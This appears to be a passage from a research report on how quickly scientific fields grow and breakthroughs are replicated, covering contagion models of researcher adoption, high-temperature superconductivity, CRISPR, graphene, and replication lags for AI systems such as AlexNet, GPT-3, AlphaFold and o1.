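If both groups grow by the same proportion *r* each year, then (*r* + κ)*E* = β*I* and (*r* + γ)*I* = κ*E*. Multiplying these together and cancelling *E* and *I* gives

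(*r* + κ)(*r* + γ) = κβ

The formula leaves out recruitment because recruits join the susceptible group, which is not yet in short supply. For nanotubes, κ = 0.50, β = 0.99 and γ = 0.10 give *r* ≈ 0.43 a year, so the number of adopters doubles every 1.6 years. The formula gives doubling times of about 1.4 years for quantum computing, 1.9 for H5N1 influenza, 2.3 for cosmic strings and 6.8 for prions.

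If better tools let nanotube researchers publish two months after first encountering the idea, instead of two years, κ would be 6 and *r* would rise to about 0.78, so the field would double every 0.9 years. Making learning 12 times as fast would therefore make growth only 1.8 times as fast. Even if learning took no time, *r* could not exceed β − γ, or 0.89, because growth would still be limited by how fast adopters reach new people.

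Doubling the contact rate with latency still at two years would give a growth rate of 0.71, nearly as high as the twelvefold cut in latency gives. Making both changes would give 1.49, and the number of adopters would double in under six months. Tools like those in Fujimura's case probably raise the contact rate and cut latency to some extent, because a manual shortens training and also reaches people who have never met an adopter. The contact rates in the table come from fields where much of the learning was in person, and the rate could be much higher in a field that spreads its methods as free software.

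### From new authors to new papers

The six fields grew along very different curves. Bettencourt and colleagues found a much simpler pattern when they ignored the calendar and compared each year's new papers with its new authors:

new papers = *C* × (new authors)^α

The constant *C* sets the scale, and the exponent α measures how the number of new papers grows with the number of new authors. If α is 1, twice as many new authors means twice as many new papers. Doubling the new authors multiplied the new papers by 2.5 in nanotube research, where α was 1.32, but by only 1.7 in prion research, where it was 0.78. The exponent was also above 1 for cosmological inflation (1.28) and cosmic strings (1.13), and below 1 for H5N1 influenza (0.87). For quantum computing it was 1.00 until about 1994 or 1995, and then 1.37, after new algorithms and experiments had given researchers more to do.

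Bettencourt and colleagues interpret an exponent above 1 as a sign that individual productivity is rising and the field is opening up, and an exponent below 1 as a sign that opportunities are shrinking. That interpretation is doubtful, because researchers who entered the field earlier also write papers. If a field gains 100 authors every year, and each writes one paper a year for ten years, it produces 100 papers in its first year and 1,000 in its tenth. Papers per new author rise tenfold, although nobody has become more productive. Team size matters too, since a paper with eight authors adds eight to the author count but only one to the paper count.

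*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems in a study of computer science from 2010 to 2025. It counts everyone who published in a given year, not only newcomers, and splits each paper equally among its authors. The number of papers then equals the number of authors times their average output, so growth in papers can be divided exactly into growth in authors and growth in average output. In AI and related areas on the preprint site arXiv, growth in authors accounted for 102.7 percent of the growth in papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The figure exceeds 100 because average output fell slightly. Crediting each paper only to its first author gives 97.4 percent.

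AI researchers as a group have not become noticeably more or less productive by this measure, so a surge in AI papers has mostly meant a surge in researchers. Although the average has stayed flat, newcomers to computer science on arXiv publish less than the average, and people who stay publish more than they used to. Most of the newcomers had already published elsewhere. Some were moving into a new subject, but others may only have started posting their usual work on arXiv, which would make a field appear to gain researchers faster than it does.

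### How far to trust the estimates

The contagion model fits all six fields well, but Bettencourt and colleagues could adjust five rates and four starting populations to make it fit. For nanotubes, they had only about 15 years of data to fit. They also chose the form of recruitment for each field, and for quantum computing they set recruitment to begin in 1990. They acknowledge that models with several training stages or a changing contact rate might describe quantum computing as well as theirs does.

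Quite different parameters can produce the same early curve. By the growth formula, nanotube research would also grow at 0.43 a year with a latency of one year and a contact rate of 0.76, or with a latency of four years and a contact rate of 1.45. Counting authors during the growth phase can't distinguish these cases. The later levelling-off helps to separate them, but nanotube research had not reached it. The paper's narrow margin on the nanotube latency (κ = 0.50 ± 0.03) covers only the spread among good fits of one model, not the chance that the model is wrong.

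Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2010) found this trade-off in real data in *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* They followed research on kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, as it spread through 171 scientific disciplines between 1985 and 2007. The best latency was 15.5 years when they fitted the model to the number of disciplines that had taken up kinesin, but four years when they fitted it to predict which disciplines had done so. A longer latency with a higher transmission rate gave much the same results as a shorter latency with a lower one. These times are for whole disciplines, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the 1.4 to five years for individual researchers, but the fourfold disagreement is a reason to treat both sets of estimates with caution.

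The version with a 15.5-year latency came within 4.5 disciplines of the true total at every point. A simpler model with no latency was off by up to 8.9, but it was better at identifying which disciplines had adopted the topic. So matching the total closely is weak evidence that a model has the mechanism right. A test did support one part of the mechanism, since the no-latency model did much better when the chance of transmission depended on how heavily disciplines already cited each other. With equal links between disciplines, its largest error was 19.6.

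Reproductive numbers are less certain than latencies because they depend on how long an adopter stays active. Bettencourt and colleagues used cumulative counts of authors, which never fall, so the data don't directly record anyone leaving. If nanotube researchers passed the idea on for one year instead of ten, a contact rate of 2.67 would give the same early growth, but R₀ would be 2.7 instead of 9.7. Counting every author of a nanotube paper as an adopter for life would raise R₀ above 9.7. Publication records could show when each author stopped, as the paper suggests, and that would remove much of the uncertainty.

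The R₀ of 64 for inflation is the least reliable estimate. With those parameters, the formula predicts that adopters double every six months, but the number of inflation authors actually rose in a nearly straight line for more than 20 years. The model fits that line because its susceptible researchers run out early, after which the field grows only as fast as new people arrive, at 7 percent a year. Bettencourt and colleagues note that the fit is not very sensitive to the contact rate, which is what makes R₀ so large. Excluding inflation, the estimates of R₀ range from about 2 to 10.

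Some of the other parameters are hard to interpret. Recruitment in nanotubes and quantum computing is 40 to 50 percent a year in the paper's text, but 4 percent and 103 percent in its table. According to the text, repeated contacts (ρ) were unnecessary except in the prion case, where the fitted value is 18.4. At that value, if a tenth of the prion population had adopted the idea, repeated contacts would cut the average time before exposed researchers start publishing from 4.5 years to about six months.

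The number of authors counted in a field depends on the search used to find them. In the 2008 paper, carbon nanotubes had more authors than any other field. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) lists only 4,190 nanotube authors through 2011, compared with 14,620 for prions through 2005. The 2008 paper's model started with about 30,000 people susceptible to nanotubes, so at least one of the searches must have defined the field oddly.

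The contagion equations have no term for whether an idea is true. Cosmic strings and inflation were rival explanations of how structure formed in the universe, and about 15 percent of researchers publishing in the two fields wrote about both. When new measurements of the cosmic microwave background favoured inflation, more researchers turned to it and fewer entered cosmic strings. A contagion model can be fitted to that change afterwards but could not have predicted it. The 2008 model also predicted that quantum computing would start levelling off within five to ten years, but the field went on to a much larger boom.

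The estimates still suggest that, in ordinary science, researchers usually take a year or more to go from first meeting an idea to publishing with it, and that the number of adopters in a successful field doubles every year or two when growth is fastest. The first estimate fits what is known about training, and the second is based on growth visible in the author counts. It is much less clear how much of that growth comes from contact and how much from training or recruitment.

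### Newer models

A research area can attract many newcomers without becoming a connected field. Bettencourt and Kaiser link any two researchers who have written a paper together, and look for the point at which most authors belong to one connected network. This happened at about 157 authors in carbon nanotubes and about 6,285 in sustainability science, where researchers came from many specialties. The number of links usually grows faster than the number of authors. In nanotechnology as a whole, links grow as the number of authors raised to the power 1.36, so when the number of authors doubles, the average author has about 28 percent more links. Of the fields Bettencourt and Kaiser had examined, only cold fusion showed no clear increase in links per author. The contagion model holds the contact rate fixed, but these results suggest that contact often becomes easier as a field forms.

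In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) traced movement within computer science from 1990 to 2025. They labelled each author each year as working mainly on AI, systems or theory, and found 918,862 changes of label. Of these, 53.8 percent were moves into AI. The other 46.2 percent were moves into systems or theory, and all of them could have been from AI, so AI's net gain from these moves may have been as small as 70,000 over 36 years. The labels are also noisy, since someone who writes one paper a year changes label whenever that paper falls in a different area.

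The researchers most likely to move into AI had published more papers than about 82 percent of their peers. Lu and colleagues describe them as mid-career, but the likelihood of moving peaks at an academic age of 31.8. If academic age counts years since a first paper, as it normally does, these researchers are close to retirement. Either way, the result conflicts with the idea that most people who join a bandwagon are students. However, the figures leave out students who start out in AI, because they had no earlier field label to change.

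Lu and colleagues also model the growth of ideas instead of people. They count a noun as an idea if it appears in at least ten abstracts in two successive years, and fit an S-shaped curve to the number of ideas in use. Growth slows as the number approaches a ceiling. AlexNet, the transformer and large language models each raised that ceiling. The number of active ideas later fell slightly below the ceiling after AlexNet, and far below it after the transformer. The researchers conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up their ideas sooner, but a field that settles on common terms will also use fewer distinct nouns, even if it hasn't run short of ideas. For language models, the apparent decline rests on the last few years of data, which Lu and colleagues say is too short a period for a firm claim.

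Scientists' use of particular language models gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes when a tool is easy to obtain. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counts the papers that cite each model and finds that the number typically peaks about 3.6 years after release. Newer models rise faster and fade sooner. In the contagion model, this would mean that latency and active time are both shrinking. But some papers cite a model without using it, and part of the trend may arise because recent models have not been out long enough to show a late peak.

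As more researchers join a field, each also has more to read. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models a community of *N* researchers who each act about once per unit of time. A researcher at the frontier of knowledge pushes it forward one step, and anyone behind it spends the turn catching up. Even though everyone knows where the frontier is, it advances only about √(2*N*/π) steps per unit of time. That is about eight steps for a community of 100 and 80 for one of 10,000, so a hundred times as many people make progress ten times as fast. In the larger community, fewer than one action in a hundred produces anything new.

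If researchers instead learn from colleagues picked at random, the speed has a limit however large the community becomes. When they spend half their time learning, that limit is about 1.36 steps, compared with one step for a researcher working alone and innovating full time. Real communities presumably lie between these extremes, and Nunn and colleagues leave out the division of labour, which lets a large field work on many frontiers at once. But if the square-root rule held for nanotubes, a field whose adopters doubled every 1.6 years would double its rate of progress only every 3.2 years.

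## How fast performance improves after a discovery

The oncogene case showed that a field can attract many researchers without getting much better results, so performance needs its own measure. High-temperature superconductivity has an unusually good one in the critical temperature, below which a material superconducts. Many laboratories can measure it, and the record goes back to 1911, when researchers found that mercury superconducts at 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C.

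### From 23 to 93 kelvin

By 1973 the record temperature for superconductivity had reached 23.2 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium, and it stayed there for 13 years. *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller's 1987 Nobel lecture, describes how they began searching among oxides at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1983. They found nothing for two years. In late 1985 Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that conducted electricity like a metal. The French chemists were interested in catalysis and had measured it only down to −100 °C. Bednorz made his own samples in a day, but a visit from IBM's research director and then a long vacation delayed the measurement until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, by varying the composition and the heat treatment, he and Müller had samples whose resistance began to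 drop at 35 K.

Their paper appeared in September 1986 and claimed only "possible" superconductivity in its title. Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, recall that it attracted little notice at first, because physicists had seen many false alarms and the paper had no magnetic data. But groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing, which had also been looking for superconductors among oxides, saw its importance at once. A Japanese newspaper reported Tokyo's confirmation on 28 November. On 4 December, at a meeting in Boston, Ching-Wu Chu announced that his Houston group had reproduced the result, and Koichi Kitazawa of Tokyo followed with magnetic evidence. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, writes that many in the field probably remember that meeting as the real beginning.

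Chu's group then put the lanthanum compound under pressure, and its critical temperature rose to 52 K. Pressure pushes atoms closer together, and Chu reasoned that smaller atoms in the crystal would do the same without external pressure. One of his ideas was to replace lanthanum with yttrium. On 12 January 1987 a sample in Houston showed a magnetic sign of superconductivity at about 96 K, but it had degraded by the next day, and for two weeks nobody there could reproduce the result.

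Later that month Chu's former student Maw-Kuen Wu, working in Alabama with two of his own students, made a stable yttrium compound that superconducted at 93 K. Riordon writes in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* that the team checked the result by replacing the liquid helium in their apparatus with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K. The paper came out on 2 March. On 18 March, 51 speakers presented results at a packed session of the American Physical Society that ran into the next morning. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that year.

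The step from 35 to 93 K, the larger of the two historical discontinuities in this field, took less than six months between the two publications. Counted from Bednorz's first measurement, it took more than 13 months, over half of which passed before the first paper appeared. An outside observer would therefore have had less than six months' warning of the 93 K result.

The temperature kept rising for a while. A thallium compound reached 125 K in 1988, and a mercury compound reached 133 K in 1993.

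### Papers, materials and temperature

Papers on the subject came quickly too. *On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami* (Pendlebury, 1988) reports several hundred superconductivity publications in early 1987, and nearly 1,000 citations to the 1986 paper by March 1988. For *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, Barth and Marx searched the chemical literature in 2006 for the main family of copper-oxide compounds, or cuprates. They found about 65,000 articles and patents, only 25 of them from before 1985. Output peaked around 1989 and then fell by 70 to 80 percent.

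Barth and Marx also drew a straight line through the falling number of papers on superconductivity as a whole. *Slow death for a hot topic* (Durrani, 2006) reports that the number fell from about 8,500 in 1990 to 4,400 in 2006, and that the line reached zero between 2010 and 2015. The field survived, and *The Crucial Things in Science Often Happen Quite Unexpectedly* (Kremer, Bussmann-Holder and colleagues, 2020) found that papers on high-temperature superconductivity peaked at about 3,100 in 1991 and then levelled off at about 1,400 a year. In the database used for that study, the total for all superconductivity stayed near 6,500 a year. The two studies used different databases and search terms, which evidently can determine whether the number of papers on a subject appears to halve or hold steady.

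The number of new materials depends even more on how a new material is defined. Chemical Abstracts, an index of the chemical literature, had registered about 30,000 cuprate compounds by 2006, but it counts a change of just over 0.01 in the proportion of one element as a new compound. Chu and colleagues count a little over 200 cuprate superconductors, in seven families.

Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, took a third approach and grouped 167,500 entries in a crystal-structure database by similarity. One group, cuprates with altered compositions, has 378 entries, none from before 1987. They report a rate of 22.3 entries a year after 1986. But 378 entries average only 13 a year from 1987 to 2015, when the data end, so the higher figure presumably covers a shorter period.

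| Date | Record at ordinary pressure | Papers | Cuprate materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 23 K | Almost none on cuprates | No entries in the structural group |
| March 1987 | 93 K | Several hundred since the discovery | First entries that year |
| 1991 | 125 K | Peak of about 3,100 a year | About 22 new entries a year |
| 2006 | 133 K | About 65,000 in total | About 30,000 registered compounds |
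| 2015–2020 | 133 K | About 1,400 a year | Over 200 superconductors in seven families |

The record is now 151 K, about 128 K above its level before the discovery. Researchers had achieved 70 K of that gain, or 55 percent, by March 1987, 80 percent by 1988, and 86 percent by 1993. More than half of the gain therefore came with the first several hundred of 65,000 papers, roughly 1 percent of the literature. Publication peaked between 1989 and 1991, when the record was not rising, so the number of papers was a poor guide to when progress was fastest.

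Many of the later papers measured the properties of the new compounds or tried to explain why they superconduct, which physicists still dispute. This work was useful, but it did little to raise the record transition temperature.

### The record since 1993

The 133 K record at ordinary pressure stood for more than 30 years, until Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) broke it with the same mercury compound in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. Physicists had known since 1994 that squeezing this compound raises its critical temperature to as much as 164 K, but the gain disappeared when they released the pressure. The team squeezed a crystal about a tenth of a millimetre wide, cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure very quickly, which preserved part of the squeezed state. One sample had a critical temperature of 158 K at 18.9 gigapascals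 (GPa), nearly 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, and 151 K after the release.

The improved state is fragile. One sample's critical temperature fell little over three days at 77 K, but warming another sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K. Deng and colleagues once saw a hint of superconductivity at 172 K but could not reproduce it. Even with the new record, the highest critical temperature has risen by an average of only 0.55 K a year since 1993, close to the 0.41 K a year that AI Impacts calculated for the period before 1986. The fast period in between lasted about seven years, and most of the progress came in the first 18 months.

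Under sustained high pressure, a different class of materials has raised the record well above the 164 K reached in 1994. A compound of hydrogen and sulfur reached 203 K in 2015, and a compound of hydrogen and lanthanum reached about 250 K in 2019. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 298 K, or 25 °C, in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen at 260 GPa, about 2.6 million atmospheres.

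The researchers observed zero resistance in two of their pressure cells, and magnetic fields lowered the critical temperature, as expected for a superconductor. The samples were too small to test directly whether they expel a magnetic field, which is the other standard proof. One team produced all 13 successful runs. This calls for some caution, because *Nature* published a claim of superconductivity at 288 K and similar pressure in 2020 and retracted it two years later.

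A better search method greatly helped researchers find these hydrogen compounds. Song and colleagues write that progress was slow for decades, until computer programs could predict which crystal structures would be stable and superconduct. A program had predicted their compound and its critical temperature before they made it. Experiments remained difficult, though. Theorists proposed a calcium hydride in 2012, and experimenters took ten years to confirm it.

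### From a record to a product

A superconductor that works in liquid nitrogen is much cheaper to cool than one that needs liquid helium, and in 1987 newspapers expected it to transform the power grid. Manufacturers were selling superconducting filters for mobile-phone base stations by the late 1990s. In 2001 a utility in Copenhagen connected a 30-metre superconducting cable to its grid as a trial. Large magnets took even longer. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems ran a fusion magnet at 20 tesla. The magnet contained about 270 kilometres of superconducting tape.

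The cuprates are brittle ceramics, which makes them hard to form into wire. They also consist of many small crystals, and current passes poorly from one to the next unless the crystals line up within a few degrees. Manufacturers had to learn to grow the material as a thin, aligned layer on kilometres of metal tape. The critical temperature does not reflect any of this. Engineers mostly did not use the compounds with higher critical temperatures than the 93 K yttrium compound. Chu and colleagues still consider that compound and its close relatives the best choice for applications, because they are robust and perform well in strong magnetic fields.

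Research on applications was still growing more than 20 years after papers on high-temperature superconductivity had peaked. *Bridging Superconductors with UN Development Goals* (2024) counts the papers published each year that mention both superconductors and applications: 3 in 1986, 44 in 1990, 410 in 2000 and 754 in 2015. *High Field Magnet Programme* (2025), a submission to Europe's planning for particle physics, lists two types of high-temperature superconductor on the market and attributes the recent growth in tape production to private investment in fusion. *The 2025 Roadmaps for the US Magnet Development Program* (2025) calls these investments "extraordinary", but still lists damage from strain and protection against sudden loss of superconductivity among the problems to solve.

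Most of the improvement in the record temperature came early, but much of the improvement in useful performance came decades after the discovery, whether measured by the current that a kilometre of tape can carry or by the tape's price.

### CRISPR and graphene

CRISPR gene editing spread through laboratories about as fast as the superconductors did. In June 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that a bacterial protein, Cas9, could cut DNA at almost any place they chose. A short strand of RNA guides the protein to the matching stretch of DNA, so targeting a new gene only requires a new piece of RNA. A group in Vilnius had independently reached much the same result and published it that September. In January 2013 several groups reported that the method worked in human cells, and biologists around the world began using it.

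Medical uses took much longer. In October 2016, doctors in Chengdu gave a lung-cancer patient his own immune cells after editing them with CRISPR. The first approved CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, treats sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder by editing a patient's blood stem cells. British regulators approved it in November 2023, more than 11 years after the original paper. The method kept improving during those years. In 2016, for example, David Liu's group at Harvard introduced base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands.

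Research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, advanced quickly, but industry was slow to use it. Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and colleagues in Manchester published their method for isolating it in October 2004. They peeled flakes from graphite with adhesive tape, which any laboratory could afford. A Columbia University group published its own measurements 13 months later. By 2008 researchers had increased its electron mobility, a measure of how easily electrons move through it, about twentyfold by suspending the sheet so that nothing touched it. By 2013 a sports company was selling tennis rackets with graphene in the frame.

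| Breakthrough and publication date | Months to first replication | Months to first large improvement | Months to first practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature superconductivity, September 1986 | 2 | 6 (93 K) | Roughly 130–160 (base-station filters) |
| CRISPR gene editing, June 2012 | 2 (parallel discovery) or 6 | 6 (editing in human cells) | 52 (first patient); 137 (first approved therapy) |
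| Graphene, October 2004 | 13 | About 42 (electron mobility) | About 100 (sports equipment) |

The last column depends heavily on what counts as practical. CRISPR was a practical tool for biologists within a year. Graphene has been used in tennis rackets, but that is a very modest use for a material that was supposed to replace silicon, which it has not yet done. It has no band gap, the property that lets a semiconductor switch current off, so a plain graphene transistor leaks too much current for ordinary computer logic. Quality has also been a problem. In 2018 Antonio Castro Neto's group in Singapore tested flakes that 60 companies were selling as graphene, and most of the products contained less than 10 percent graphene.

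Carbon nanotubes, which attracted researchers quickly in the contagion model, have a similar history. Researchers built transistors from single nanotubes in 1998, seven years after Iijima's paper. A Stanford team built a simple computer with 178 nanotube transistors in 2013, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a processor with more than 14,000 in 2019, when ordinary silicon chips had billions. Production usually yields a mixture in which about a third of the tubes conduct like metals, and one metallic tube in the wrong place can ruin a transistor. Nanotubes found a larger market as an additive that makes battery electrodes and plastics more conductive, a use for which a mixture is good enough.

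The boom in two-dimensional materials after graphene would also be hard to see in a count of new compounds. Nguyen and colleagues' database shows no jump when the boom began, because researchers were peeling thin layers from bulk crystals it already contained. The cuprates produced a clear jump because chemists had to make new compounds.

### What sets the pace

In the cases where performance improved fast, researchers could try out the discovery quickly, with materials, equipment and skills they mostly already had. Bednorz made his samples in a day from ordinary chemicals, and the laboratories in Tokyo and Houston already had the furnaces and measuring equipment. Biologists who took up CRISPR already knew how to grow human cells and get new DNA into them, partly from working with older, clumsier editing tools.

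Quick trials matter even more when many laboratories can run them at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding a better superconductor takes 1,000 samples and each laboratory can test two a week. One laboratory would need almost ten years, while fifty would need only ten weeks if they all tested different samples. Real laboratories duplicate some of each other's work, so they save less time than this, but working in parallel is probably how many laboratories could achieve in a few months with cuprates what decades of work on metals had not.

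Experiments at 260 GPa are difficult, and few laboratories have the equipment for them. Song and colleagues made about ten unsuccessful attempts between 200 and 250 GPa before they raised the pressure further.

Performance also improves faster when success is easy to measure. A physicist who reads that a material superconducts at 93 K knows what temperature to beat, and can tell within hours whether a new sample beats it. Gene editors can sequence the DNA to check for the intended change. Graphene had no single target. A sheet with excellent electron mobility may be too small or too expensive, and battery manufacturers want different properties from chip manufacturers.

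Cheap trials and a clear measure won't help if there is little room for improvement. Three families of superconductor suggest how much this matters, since many of the same laboratories could study all of them and critical temperature was the measure for each. The cuprates went from 35 to 125 K in under two years. Magnesium diboride, a simple compound that chemists had known for half a century, turned out in 2001 to superconduct at 39 K. Barth and Marx found about 3,000 papers on it by 2006, yet its critical temperature has hardly risen since the discovery. The nickelates, oxides based on nickel, are in between. They went from about 80 K in 2023 to 100.5 K in August 2026, all under high pressure (Zhu 2026, *Superconducting transition temperature of nickel oxides passes 100 K*). Nobody could have predicted from the first paper on each family, or from the number of researchers who then took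 it up, how far and how fast its critical temperature would rise.

Medical trials impose a delay that extra researchers can't remove. The main test of Casgevy in sickle-cell disease was whether patients went at least 12 months without a severe pain crisis, and 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up did. More hospitals could have recruited patients faster, but researchers would still have had to follow each patient for at least a year.

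Rules don't slow researchers who ignore them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, despite a broad consensus that this was unsafe, and a court later sent him to prison. Regulators can also allow a treatment sooner when the case for it is strong. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a deadly metabolic disease with a base editor designed for his particular mutation. The team designed, tested and manufactured the editor in only about six months, but they drew on more than a decade of work on editing and delivery.

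## How fast AI breakthroughs have been copied and extended

AI research avoids most of the physical delays that held up gene therapies and superconducting tape. To test a published method, a group needs a description of it and some data, which it can often download, and enough computing power, which it can often rent. The lags in AI should therefore be short, and most have been, but the first strict replication of GPT-3 took almost two years.

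### Image recognition and the first language models

AlexNet, built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won the annual ImageNet competition in October 2012. It failed to identify the main object within five guesses in 15.3 percent of photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two video-game graphics cards. The team published the design that December and released its main code. In October 2013 a Berkeley group released its own version, which was almost as accurate. A month later the start-up Clarifai won the next competition with an error rate below 12 percent.

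Matching the result and clearly improving on it therefore each took at most 13 months. The true lag was probably shorter, because the competition was held only once a year and an improvement made in March would not have shown up until November.

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a translation system and released code within days. Their largest version trained for three and a half days on eight processors. By November a team at Salesforce had modified the design and reported slightly better translations. Researchers took longer to find other uses for the transformer. OpenAI's GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 and Google's BERT that October. Both learned from large amounts of ordinary text before their developers adapted them to particular tasks. Training GPT-1 took about a month on eight processors, which many laboratories could have afforded in 2017, so money doesn't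 explain the delay.

Google released BERT's code and the trained network within weeks of publishing the paper. In March 2019 the Allen Institute for AI published SciBERT, a version trained on scientific papers. In July 2019 Facebook and the University of Washington published RoBERTa, which began as a replication study. The two teams found that Google had stopped training BERT too early, and that nearly the same design performed clearly better when trained on more text with more compute.

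Cao and Li (2026), in *Constructing BERT Models*, traced the BERT family through 4,208 papers published from 2018 to 2024. They started with 477,718 AI papers and selected the 9,485 whose abstracts contained "BERT". They used a language model to remove false matches such as "Hilbert", and it agreed with human labels on 97 percent of 500 test sentences. They gave each paper a generation score based on chains of citations, so a variant of a variant scores higher than a direct descendant of BERT.

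Papers from later generations had slightly larger and more experienced teams, narrower topics and fewer citations. Cao and Li report that moving from the lowest score to the highest reduces three-year citations by 1.52. But their regression uses a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient implies that the highest-scoring papers get about 22 percent (e^−1.52) as many citations as the lowest-scoring ones. Few papers are that far apart, and a more typical difference of one standard deviation, about two generations, implies roughly 20 percent fewer citations after three years and 7 percent fewer after one. Citation counts in the data are also capped at 25, which hides most of the famous early papers' lead.

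The small difference in the first year suggests that researchers noticed late variants almost as quickly as early ones. The average paper in the sample came out about three years after BERT, when GPT-3 was more than a year old. As with the cuprates, the number of papers would have peaked well after the advance that prompted them. Only about 15 percent of the papers had an author from industry, so universities could evidently afford to work with BERT.

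### GPT-3 and the price of a large model

GPT-3 was much more expensive. OpenAI published a detailed paper in May 2020 but did not release the trained network, and users could access it only through OpenAI's servers. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, examines what happened next in nine case studies.

By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had a better model called Gopher. It published nothing about Gopher for another year, so outsiders learned of it 18 months after the paper. Other developers announced comparable models from May 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt at an explicit replication, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture and scores within 2 percent of the original. Few of the other AI cases here would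 meet that standard.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and hardware to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they did not build one sooner because they did not know how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. For almost everyone else, the main obstacle was compute. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that its total compute, including experiments and failed runs, cost $49 million. For OPT-175B, his estimates are $1.7 million and $6 million. He is 85 percent confident that no academic group, very small company, independent collective or state laboratory publicly built such a model on its own in those two years.

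Newer chips account for much of the fall in price, and a published insight soon reduced it further. The compute to train a language model is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so *C* ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that such models were too large for the amount of text they had seen. By its formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and about 1.17 trillion tokens should perform as well for 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of the compute.

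These prices give a rough estimate of how long a poorer group has to wait. The price fell from $12 million to $1.7 million in two years, or by a factor of about 2.7 a year. If that rate continued, a group that could spend *B* dollars on the final run would wait ln($12 million / *B*) / ln(2.7) years. A group with $1 million would wait two and a half years and one with $100,000 nearly five, while a rival as rich as OpenAI would not have to wait at all. The rate comes from only two projects, one before and one after a change in chips, so the waits could easily be off by a factor of two.

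### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a blind prediction contest by a wide margin in November 2020. DeepMind at first gave only a short talk on how it worked. Using that outline, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and posted the results in June 2021.

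DeepMind published the full AlphaFold 2 method in July 2021, with code for making predictions but not for training. Training had taken about 11 days on 128 processor cores. In June 2022, 19 months after the contest and 11 months after the paper, the OpenFold project released a version that it had trained from scratch and that was about as accurate. At the next contest, whose results came out in December 2022, several groups beat the standard AlphaFold 2, mostly by building on it.

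AlphaFold 3 extended structure prediction to how proteins bind to other molecules. DeepMind published it in May 2024 with a detailed description but no code, and researchers could use it only through a website with strict limits. Four months later, in September, the start-up Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy. DeepMind released its code for non-commercial use in November, and six days later a group at MIT released Boltz-1, which anyone could use commercially. The group's Boltz-2, released in June 2025, could also estimate how tightly a drug candidate binds to its target.

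Outsiders took 19 months to match AlphaFold 2 but only four to match AlphaFold 3, even though DeepMind had released code for AlphaFold 2 and not for AlphaFold 3. This is probably because many people had spent the years in between working with AlphaFold 2. In the contagion model's terms, a large exposed group already existed, as it did for carbon nanotubes.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, measured how far AlphaFold 2 spread among scientists. They collected papers, patents, clinical trials and protein structures from 2018 to early 2025. They then compared researchers who cited AlphaFold 2 with similar structural biologists who did not, before and after adoption. They made the same comparison for three other groups of leading methods from the same years.

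Almost 681,000 publications cite AlphaFold 2 directly or through a chain of other papers, but the comparison groups have 525,000 to 612,000, so this count is weak evidence that AlphaFold 2 had an unusual effect. Stronger evidence is that researchers who built on it submitted 45 to 49 percent more protein structures to the public database than the baseline group. The number of papers rose much less, by 2.5 percent for individual researchers and 5.1 percent for laboratories. Some of these differences may exist because better-funded or more inventive scientists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2, and matching can only partly correct for this.

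Uses outside the laboratory were still rare. Only 100 patents and 267 clinical articles cited papers that had directly cited AlphaFold 2. Biologists had likewise taken up CRISPR at once, while doctors took it up years later.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, on a single attempt, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent, and o1-preview, the version users could try that day, solved 45 percent.

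OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It also showed that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the amount of compute, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

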